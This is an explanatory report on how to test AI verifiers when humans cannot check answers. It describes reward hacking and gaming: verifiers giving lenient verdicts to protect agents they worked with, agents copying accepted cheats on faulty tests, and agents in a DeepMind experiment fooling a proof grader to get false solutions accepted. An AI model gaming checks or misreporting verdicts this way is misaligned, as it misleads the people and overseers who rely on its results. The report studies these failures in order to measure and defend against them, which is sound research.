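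A verifier that lies out of kindness does as much damage to people relying on its verdict as one that lies out of disloyalty, but the kind lie may be easier to prevent. These scenarios told the model about its past cooperation with the agent and the consequences of a failing grade, and a verifier marking a mathematical proof needs neither piece of information. Some models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, at times refused to do the tasks instead, which is less harmful because people can see a refusal and use another verifier.

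Among five Qwen3.5 models, the smaller ones generally showed more protective behaviour of all kinds, although the trend was uneven. If this holds more widely, the weaker models that people hope to use as trusted verifiers may need the most testing for such behaviour. But this evidence comes from only one model family, and the smallest model often failed to look up its history with the agent until the researchers reminded it.

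### One accepted cheat can become many

A verifier can also do lasting damage when it has no tie to the generator, because other generators learn from what it accepts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which AI agents solved programming problems, some with a faulty automated test. The agents were told not to get round the test, and could report it instead. In one experiment, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Only 4% cheated after seeing only legitimate work, according to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #4* (2026).

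Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats, the example kept some of its influence, and 34% of the agents still cheated. Newsroom America reports that in larger networks of 256 agents, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over successive rounds after the experimenters planted a cheat, although warnings from agents that followed the rules limited the spread of cheating.

Agents that copy a cheat they have seen succeed are imitating rather than colluding, but such copying means that a false acceptance rate measured one answer at a time can be badly misleading. Suppose 4 of 100 agents cheat unprompted and the verifier accepts 5% of cheats. In a typical round it catches all four. Eventually it accepts one, and if the other agents can see this, more than 90 of them may submit the same cheat in the next round. The verifier has already missed that cheat once, so it may well accept most of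 the copies.

Vaid's numbers come from experiments designed to produce cheating. In most of them, the experimenters planted the first cheat, and 14 of the 17 experiments used a single model. Results also varied greatly between models. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

An experiment at Google DeepMind was less staged, because the agents found the flaw themselves. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes 100 agents that worked together on 71 open mathematical problems and shared what they learned in a library. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent discovered a way to fool the program that graded the proofs. The trick spread over the next 27 minutes, and the agents used it to get false solutions accepted for the other 34. The grader had made no mistakes on the first 37, so no one could have predicted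 from its record that nearly half of the final results would be false.

According to the technology site tbreak, about 24% of the agents objected by auditing the fake proofs, warning others, filing complaints or proposing stronger checks. Drexler's argument relies on critics willing to expose a fault, and this case had many of them. But none had the power to stop the exploit, and the grader kept accepting the proofs.

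## How can a verifier be tested where humans do not know the answer?

Measuring a verifier's false acceptance rate requires knowing which outputs are wrong. Nobody knows this for the work where a verifier would help most, and the verifier's own verdicts can't reliably show which outputs are wrong. If a verifier accepts 80% of a generator's outputs, the generator may be right 80% of the time and the verifier perfect. The generator could also be right only 60% of the time, with the verifier accepting every right output and half of the wrong ones. The acceptance rate is the same in both cases, but in the second, a quarter of the accepted outputs are wrong.

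A verifier's good record on work that people have checked also doesn't show that it will be reliable on work they can't check. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the proof grader had made no mistakes on 37 problems before an agent found out how to fool it. The remaining tests work without an answer key or use one from easier work, and each covers only some kinds of error.

### Proof checkers and the right statement

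In Lean, someone first writes the theorem in a formal language. A proof is a record of how the theorem follows from the axioms and earlier results. A small program called the kernel checks each step against a short list of logical rules. It uses only these formal steps, so its result doesn't depend on whether an AI model found the proof by trial and error or explained it persuasively.

Checking a formal proof with a proof assistant's kernel removes blind spots about the proof that the generator and verifier might otherwise share. A language model verifier may overlook the same missing case as the generator, but the kernel will reject the proof until it covers that case. Nobody has to know beforehand whether the theorem is true or estimate the kernel's error rate from a sample, because, apart from bugs, the kernel's soundness comes from its rules and holds for every proof.

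The blind spots can also affect the statement being proved. Suppose someone wants a proof that a program sorts lists, and writes the requirement as "no item in the output is larger than the next one". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and Lean will accept a proof that it does. The missing condition is that the output must contain the same items as the input. If one AI model writes the statement and another reviews it, both may miss that condition. If a generator is rewarded for accepted proofs, a statement that is too weak also makes the reward easier to earn.

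Some mistakes come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and any number divided by zero equals zero. Someone who copies a formula from a textbook without knowing this may prove a different theorem from the one they intended.

People can test a statement without knowing whether it is true. They can try it on small cases or prove simple consequences that should follow from it. Two people can also formalise the same claim separately, then try to prove in Lean that the two versions are equivalent. If the versions are not equivalent, at least one is wrong, but equivalent versions can still be wrong if both people made the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

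Anthropic used several checks on a new mathematical result that Claude had found. Copies of Claude reviewed the proofs, looked for counterexamples, re-proved the result from scratch, and checked 54 papers to see whether anyone had found it before. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the work to understand it and relate it to earlier research. Claude and a third employee wrote a Lean version of the proof, which passed a standard validation tool called comparator. The copies of Claude share its weights, so their agreement is the weakest of these checks. The Lean version rules out a faulty proof, and the mathematicians could judge what the theorem meant.

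### What a checked theorem leaves open

Judging what a theorem means can take a lot of work. Lattice cryptography relies on the difficulty of finding particular points in a regular grid with hundreds of dimensions, a problem that researchers hope is hard even for quantum computers. A theorem about an attack may show only how fast the number of steps grows as the problem gets larger, but users need to know whether anyone could carry out the attack on their keys.

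If an attack takes quasi-polynomial time, the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size n, but far more slowly than 2ⁿ. For example, it might grow as n^(log₂ n). At n = 1,024 this is 2^100, which is far less than 2^1024 but still more steps than any computer could carry out. A theorem showing that an attack takes quasi-polynomial time can therefore be correct and important without showing whether anyone's encryption is safe.

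Lean can check the proof of such a theorem, but cryptographers still have to judge what the theorem means for security. Their judgment depends on which lattices real systems use, what resources an attack would need at real key sizes, and what researchers are likely to discover next.

Even the running time of an attack can be hard to state formally. In the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2024), a Lean user discussing how to formalise a quantum attack on lattice problems suspected that the hardest part might be showing that the ordinary, non-quantum steps run in polynomial time. A Lean function normally specifies the output for each input, but not how many steps a computer needs to compute it. Somebody first has to define what counts as a step, and if the definition is bad, the proof would still be valid but the running time it gives would be meaningless.

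People have since made such statements, including some that are evidence against an attack. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2026) pointed to a computer-checked proof by Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry about a proposed quantum algorithm for a problem closely related to lattices. The proof shows that the amount of computation the algorithm needs, divided by its chance of success, is at least 2^(n/9). At n = 900 that is 2^100, so the algorithm is not efficient.

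The easiest way to test some attacks is to run them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that people can generate fresh keys for HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, and test the attack on them. Whoever generates a key knows its secret half and can see whether the attack recovers it. Testers can therefore produce as many known answers as they want without relying on a model's judgement.

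The attack lowers the expected work for HAWK-256 from 2^64 to 2^38 steps, which a computer can run. For the larger HAWK-512, the estimate falls from 2^150 to 2^108 steps, which is still too many for any computer, so nobody can confirm the figure by running the attack. People have to rely on an analysis of how the number of steps grows.

### Tests that every correct answer must pass

Most work has no theorem to prove, but every correct version of it may share certain properties. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) uses such properties to test optimisation models written by AI. An optimisation model describes a decision, such as which vans to hire to deliver a load at the lowest cost, in mathematical form so that a program called a solver can find the best plan. Language models can write one from a description in words, but if they misread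 the description, the result often still runs and produces a plausible plan.

Li and Hai test a model by changing a number in the problem, solving it again and checking how the answer changes. A larger budget can't make the cheapest plan more expensive, so if raising the budget from 200 to 401 raises the lowest cost from 3,540 to 3,890, the model is wrong, whatever the right answer is. They also set every requirement to zero to check that the cost is zero, and swap all the data between two interchangeable products to check that the answer stays the same.

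Every correct model passes these tests, so a failure proves that the model has an error. The tests flagged none of 326 models known to be correct. An earlier method drastically cut a capacity and flagged any model whose result changed by less than 5%. It flagged 55% of the same correct models, because a resource may be so plentiful that cutting it makes no difference.

Passing the tests is much weaker evidence that a model is right than failing them is that it is wrong. When Li and Hai planted errors of five basic kinds, the tests caught 56%, which leaves a false acceptance rate of 44%. At that rate, if half of a generator's models are right, only about 69% of those that pass will be.

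Li and Hai also proved that no test of this kind can detect certain errors. One is doubling every cost in a model, which is harmless because the best plan stays the same. Another is adding an unnecessary constraint that never takes effect in the situations tested.

Omitted constraints are more worrying. When the researchers supplied a full description of the problem's structure, the tests caught every omission that the description guaranteed would show up. Without it, they caught no omissions, because they had to take the structure from the model under test, which lacked the same constraint. Across all kinds of planted error, detection fell from 44.5% to 29.2%. The lower figure is closer to what a user could expect, since few users would have the full description.

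The proof of an error also depends on reading the problem correctly. In normal use, a language model first labels each number in the text as, for example, a budget, a requirement or a cost. Li and Hai examined 155 flagged models whose final answers matched the known ones. Wrong labels had caused 77% of the flags. The other 23% of the models had real defects that did not show in the final answer, so checking it against an answer key would have missed them.

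Li and Hai compared the tests with a language model that judged each optimisation model five times and took a majority vote:

| Checker | Correct models flagged (out of 60) | Detectable planted errors flagged (out of 108) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests | 0 | 63 |
| Language model judge | 7 | 105 |
| Either | 7 | 106 |

The tests found only one error that the judge missed. Their main benefit is that 63 flags need no further review. A person would have 50 flags left to review instead of 112, and 43 of those 50 would be real errors. This division of labour should suit other work where people can list properties that any correct answer must have.

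### Contradictions as a lower bound

A similar test checks whether models that judge claims contradict themselves. Someone who accepts both that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger has made a mistake, and an observer can tell this without knowing any arithmetic. Gorbett and colleagues use such contradictions to put a lower bound on false agreement without any known answers. They give two models many pairs of opposite claims and measure the share of pairs in which both models accept both claims, which they call the consistency floor.

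In their example, two models judge 100 pairs. In 10 of the pairs, both models accept the false claim, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, and the contradiction reveals the error. In the other 4, both reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and the errors go undetected. The floor on false agreement is therefore 6%.

No analysis of the same verdicts could detect those 4 errors, because if both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller", their verdicts look the same whether they are both right or both wrong. The verdicts also give an upper bound, but it is usually too high to be useful. Suppose that, in the same example, both models are right about 80 of the other pairs and disagree about the last 10. They then accept a claim in common in 90 pairs, so an observer could conclude only that false agreement lies between 6% and 90%.

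For real models, the certified floor was well below the actual rate of shared error. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of models on three sets of claims and corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. Depending on the set, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false, but the floor was only 2% to 11%. For probes reading the models' activations, 5% to 22% of the jointly accepted claims were false, and the floor was at most 5%.

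A model can be consistently wrong, so a floor of zero doesn't show that it is accurate. Training a model to avoid contradicting itself would lower the floor towards zero without necessarily making the model more accurate, so the test is more informative if developers don't train the model to pass it. The test also needs pairs of claims in which exactly one is true. These are easy to write for sums but harder for a claim such as "this design is safe", where a badly worded opposite could leave both claims true or both false.

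### Repeated verdicts on known errors

If people can label even a small sample of the generator's mistakes, they can estimate how strongly a verifier's errors cluster. Han sets out a procedure. The developer takes problems with known answers, collects the generator's own wrong answers to them, and runs the verifier at least twice on each. Let m₁ be the share of all verdicts that accept, and m₂ the share of answers that both verdicts accept. The correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer is then

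r = (m₂ − m₁²) / (m₁(1 − m₁))

For example, suppose the verifier judges 1,000 wrong answers twice and accepts in 600 of the 2,000 verdicts, so m₁ is 0.3. If the verdicts were independent, about 90 of the answers would be accepted both times. If 153 are accepted both times instead, m₂ is 0.153 and r is 0.3. Han's earlier examples showed that a developer who ignored a correlation of this size would greatly overestimate the benefit of further checks. Han suggests that when r is high, developers should spend their money on a different kind of verifier rather than on more runs of the same one.

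The test sample must consist of errors that the AI being checked made itself. Han cites a study of 14 open models in which an average of 64.5% of the models' own errors survived self-checking, although the models caught the same errors when they were presented as coming from an outside source. A test that uses planted errors or another model's mistakes could therefore greatly understate the overlap between the errors the AI makes and the errors the verifier misses.

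Developers can also test the estimate by fitting Han's formulas to a few verdicts per answer, predicting how many wrong answers would survive a longer series of checks, and then running that series. In a simulation with eight verdicts per answer, the formulas predicted that 95.4% of the answers surviving five checks would be right, and the true figure was 95.3%. Han has not yet tried this on real models.

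The labelled sample has to come from work that people can check, and it includes only errors that somebody recognised. If the generator's mistakes on harder work are also harder to see, the verifier will accept a larger share of them than it did in the sample.

### People with help from AI

An AI model might help people label work they can't label alone, but their labels may then repeat the model's mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured this with 416 people and 3,957 items. The tasks included deciding whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous, whether a model was being deceptive, and whether factual claims were true. For each item, the researchers took the most common answer from three people.

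Without help, people were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items, people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78% of the time. People's errors were also less correlated with a model's (0.41) than Sonnet's were with those of Google's Gemini (0.60), so on these tasks a person was a more independent check than a second model.

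Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet gave three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason but no indication of confidence. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts, filled in the parts it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

| Help | Accuracy on all items | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Accuracy where the model was right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
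| Three possible answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% to 61.7% | 36.7% to 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
| Task split into parts (Gemini) | 62.5% to 64.5% | 36.2% to 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

With help, people's overall accuracy barely changed, but they corrected far fewer of Sonnet's mistakes. Out of 1,000 items, Sonnet would get about 347 wrong. People would get about 127 of these right without help and about 71 with it. They would make up most of that loss on items Sonnet had already got right, where their correct answers added nothing to Sonnet's.

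Seeing the right answer did not help people much. In one set of tasks about deception, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on its list was right, only 11% of those who picked from the list chose the right one. With Gemini's help, people often had little left to do. In a set of questions about cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts.

The records do not establish that the researchers randomly assigned people to the groups in this experiment, so some of the drop could reflect differences between the groups. But the drop was large, and similar for two different methods and models. Xu and colleagues had reported a related result in *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). Seeing a model's top two answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3% on items where the model was unsure, mainly because people adopted its correct suggestions rather than overruling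 its errors.

The effect matters for testing a verifier because its score depends on people's labels. Suppose a verifier accepts 100 wrong outputs. Raters who recognise 37 of them as wrong will record 37 false acceptances, while raters who recognise only 21 will record 21, so the same verifier will look better when the second group labels its outputs.

An alternative is to keep people's judgements separate and use them only where they are likely to be better than the model's. Shi and colleagues tried to predict where that would be from how confident the person and the model were. Across 260 set-ups, even the best rule for each set-up was on average 0.3 points worse than always relying on the more accurate of the two. A person and a model may each have information that the other lacks, but Shi and colleagues did not find a reliable way to tell when to believe which.

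### Looking for confirmation

More time and access to outside sources do not necessarily solve the problem. Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers check GPT-4's answers to 48 two-option questions on surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and translation into Lojban. The freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each question and knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had suggested as guidance.

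GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. After their research, participants were right 74% of the time without the guidance and 73% with it, a difference that chance could explain. They would have done about as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer without doing any research.

The participants' notes help explain why they grew more confident in wrong answers. Many looked for something that contradicted GPT-4, found nothing, and took this as support. But a non-expert may find nothing because the relevant fact is hard to locate or recognise. Experts judged that only 39% of GPT-4's suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. These results come from an old model and people outside their field, so an expert might do better.

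In an influential and more encouraging earlier experiment, people who chatted with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people who talked to the model for longer were less often right. They suggest that participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. The pattern doesn't prove this, because harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. If this explanation is right, people's advantage over the model would disappear once it knew everything they knew.

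Showing people arguments for both answers may help a little. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues found that these arguments made participants more accurate when the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve their accuracy overall. Participants did no better than the model alone.

Shi and colleagues suggest giving people evidence without the model's verdict, or asking for their own judgement before they see any advice. Committing to an answer first worked well for the model judge in Chenyu Zhou's experiment. This approach is less promising for people who have no idea of the answer, since they have no judgement of their own to commit to.

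### When every piece of evidence is sound

So far, each output has been either right or wrong, even if nobody knew which, but some work has no such clear standard. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider AI agents that research whether the next AI model is safe to release. The agents ultimately estimate how likely it is that the model is secretly pursuing its own goals. That estimate depends on judgments such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a larger one. Experts may disagree on such judgments, and their shared intuitions may be wrong.

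Bowkis and colleagues mainly argue that checking every piece of research would not be enough. They imagine ten papers, each giving some evidence that the new model is safe. The risk looks very low if the papers are treated as independent. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory is wrong, then the evidence in all of them is unreliable.

Suppose the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe before anyone reads the papers. Suppose also that experiments on a safe model always give a reassuring result, and experiments on an unsafe one do so half the time. Ten reassuring results from independent experiments would then reduce the chance that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 0.1%.

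Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case even an unsafe model gives a reassuring result every time. An unsafe model would then produce ten reassuring results about 10% of the time, instead of once in 1,024. After the same ten papers, the chance that the model is unsafe would be about 9%, and a hundred more papers based on the same theory would hardly change this. Han found the same kind of limit for a series of checks with a shared blind spot.

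A verifier could correctly accept each of the ten papers, with a false acceptance rate of zero, and the reader who adds up the evidence could still be badly wrong. Someone therefore has to check how the evidence fits together. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current debate methods were not designed for this, because they mostly break a claim into steps of a deductive argument, which are simple to put back together.

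Human research has this problem too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for AI research. Agents with the same weights and training may make the same errors, and training on human approval would leave the errors that people are least likely to notice. Learning from failure, the usual remedy, may also come too late if the failure is the release of a dangerous model.

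A partial remedy is to map which results depend on which assumptions, as some safety engineers already do. In the example, the map would show that all ten papers depend on one theory, which researchers could then test directly. But the map can include only dependencies that somebody has thought of. Relying on a few key papers would simplify the job, but people would then have to trust whoever chose them.

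### Testing on easier tasks

People often test skills on cases other than the ones where they will rely on them. Medical schools, for example, examine students on patients whose illnesses are known, then trust them with new patients. Developers could likewise measure a verifier on tasks that people can score and rely on its skill carrying over to harder ones. Planted-error benchmarks and chains of verifiers both depend on some form of this assumption that skill carries over.

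Bowkis and colleagues accept that skill may carry over to harder tasks, but object that nobody can confirm this without a way to score those tasks. They suggest that researchers could either develop a theory of generalisation good enough to predict when a skill will transfer or find better ways to evaluate the hard tasks themselves, though neither exists yet for the work they have in mind.

Another proposal is to use test tasks that are hard for the people doing the checking but have answers that the experimenters know. Non-experts could use a verifier on questions that experts can settle. Agents could work on research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends. Agents could also forecast groups of related events, which would test whether they can combine evidence that is not independent. Experimenters could score these forecasts once the outcomes are known.

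These tasks would be much better evidence than a benchmark of easy questions, particularly if developers use them to measure a trend. The verifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested accepted a far larger share of wrong answers from a strong generator than from a weak one. A developer who tested only the weak generator would therefore badly underestimate how often the verifier accepts a strong generator's wrong answers. Testing several generators of increasing strength would show the rate rising. The developer could then set aside the hardest tasks that people can still score, predict the verifier's error rate on them from the easier ones, and compare the prediction with the measured rate.

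If the prediction fails, there is little reason to trust the same method on work that nobody can score. If it succeeds, the result supports extending the method to slightly harder work of the same kind, but it is weaker evidence that the method will handle work that is difficult for a different reason. For instance, a verifier that has learned to find subtle errors in proofs may not be able to tell whether ten otherwise sound papers share a false assumption.
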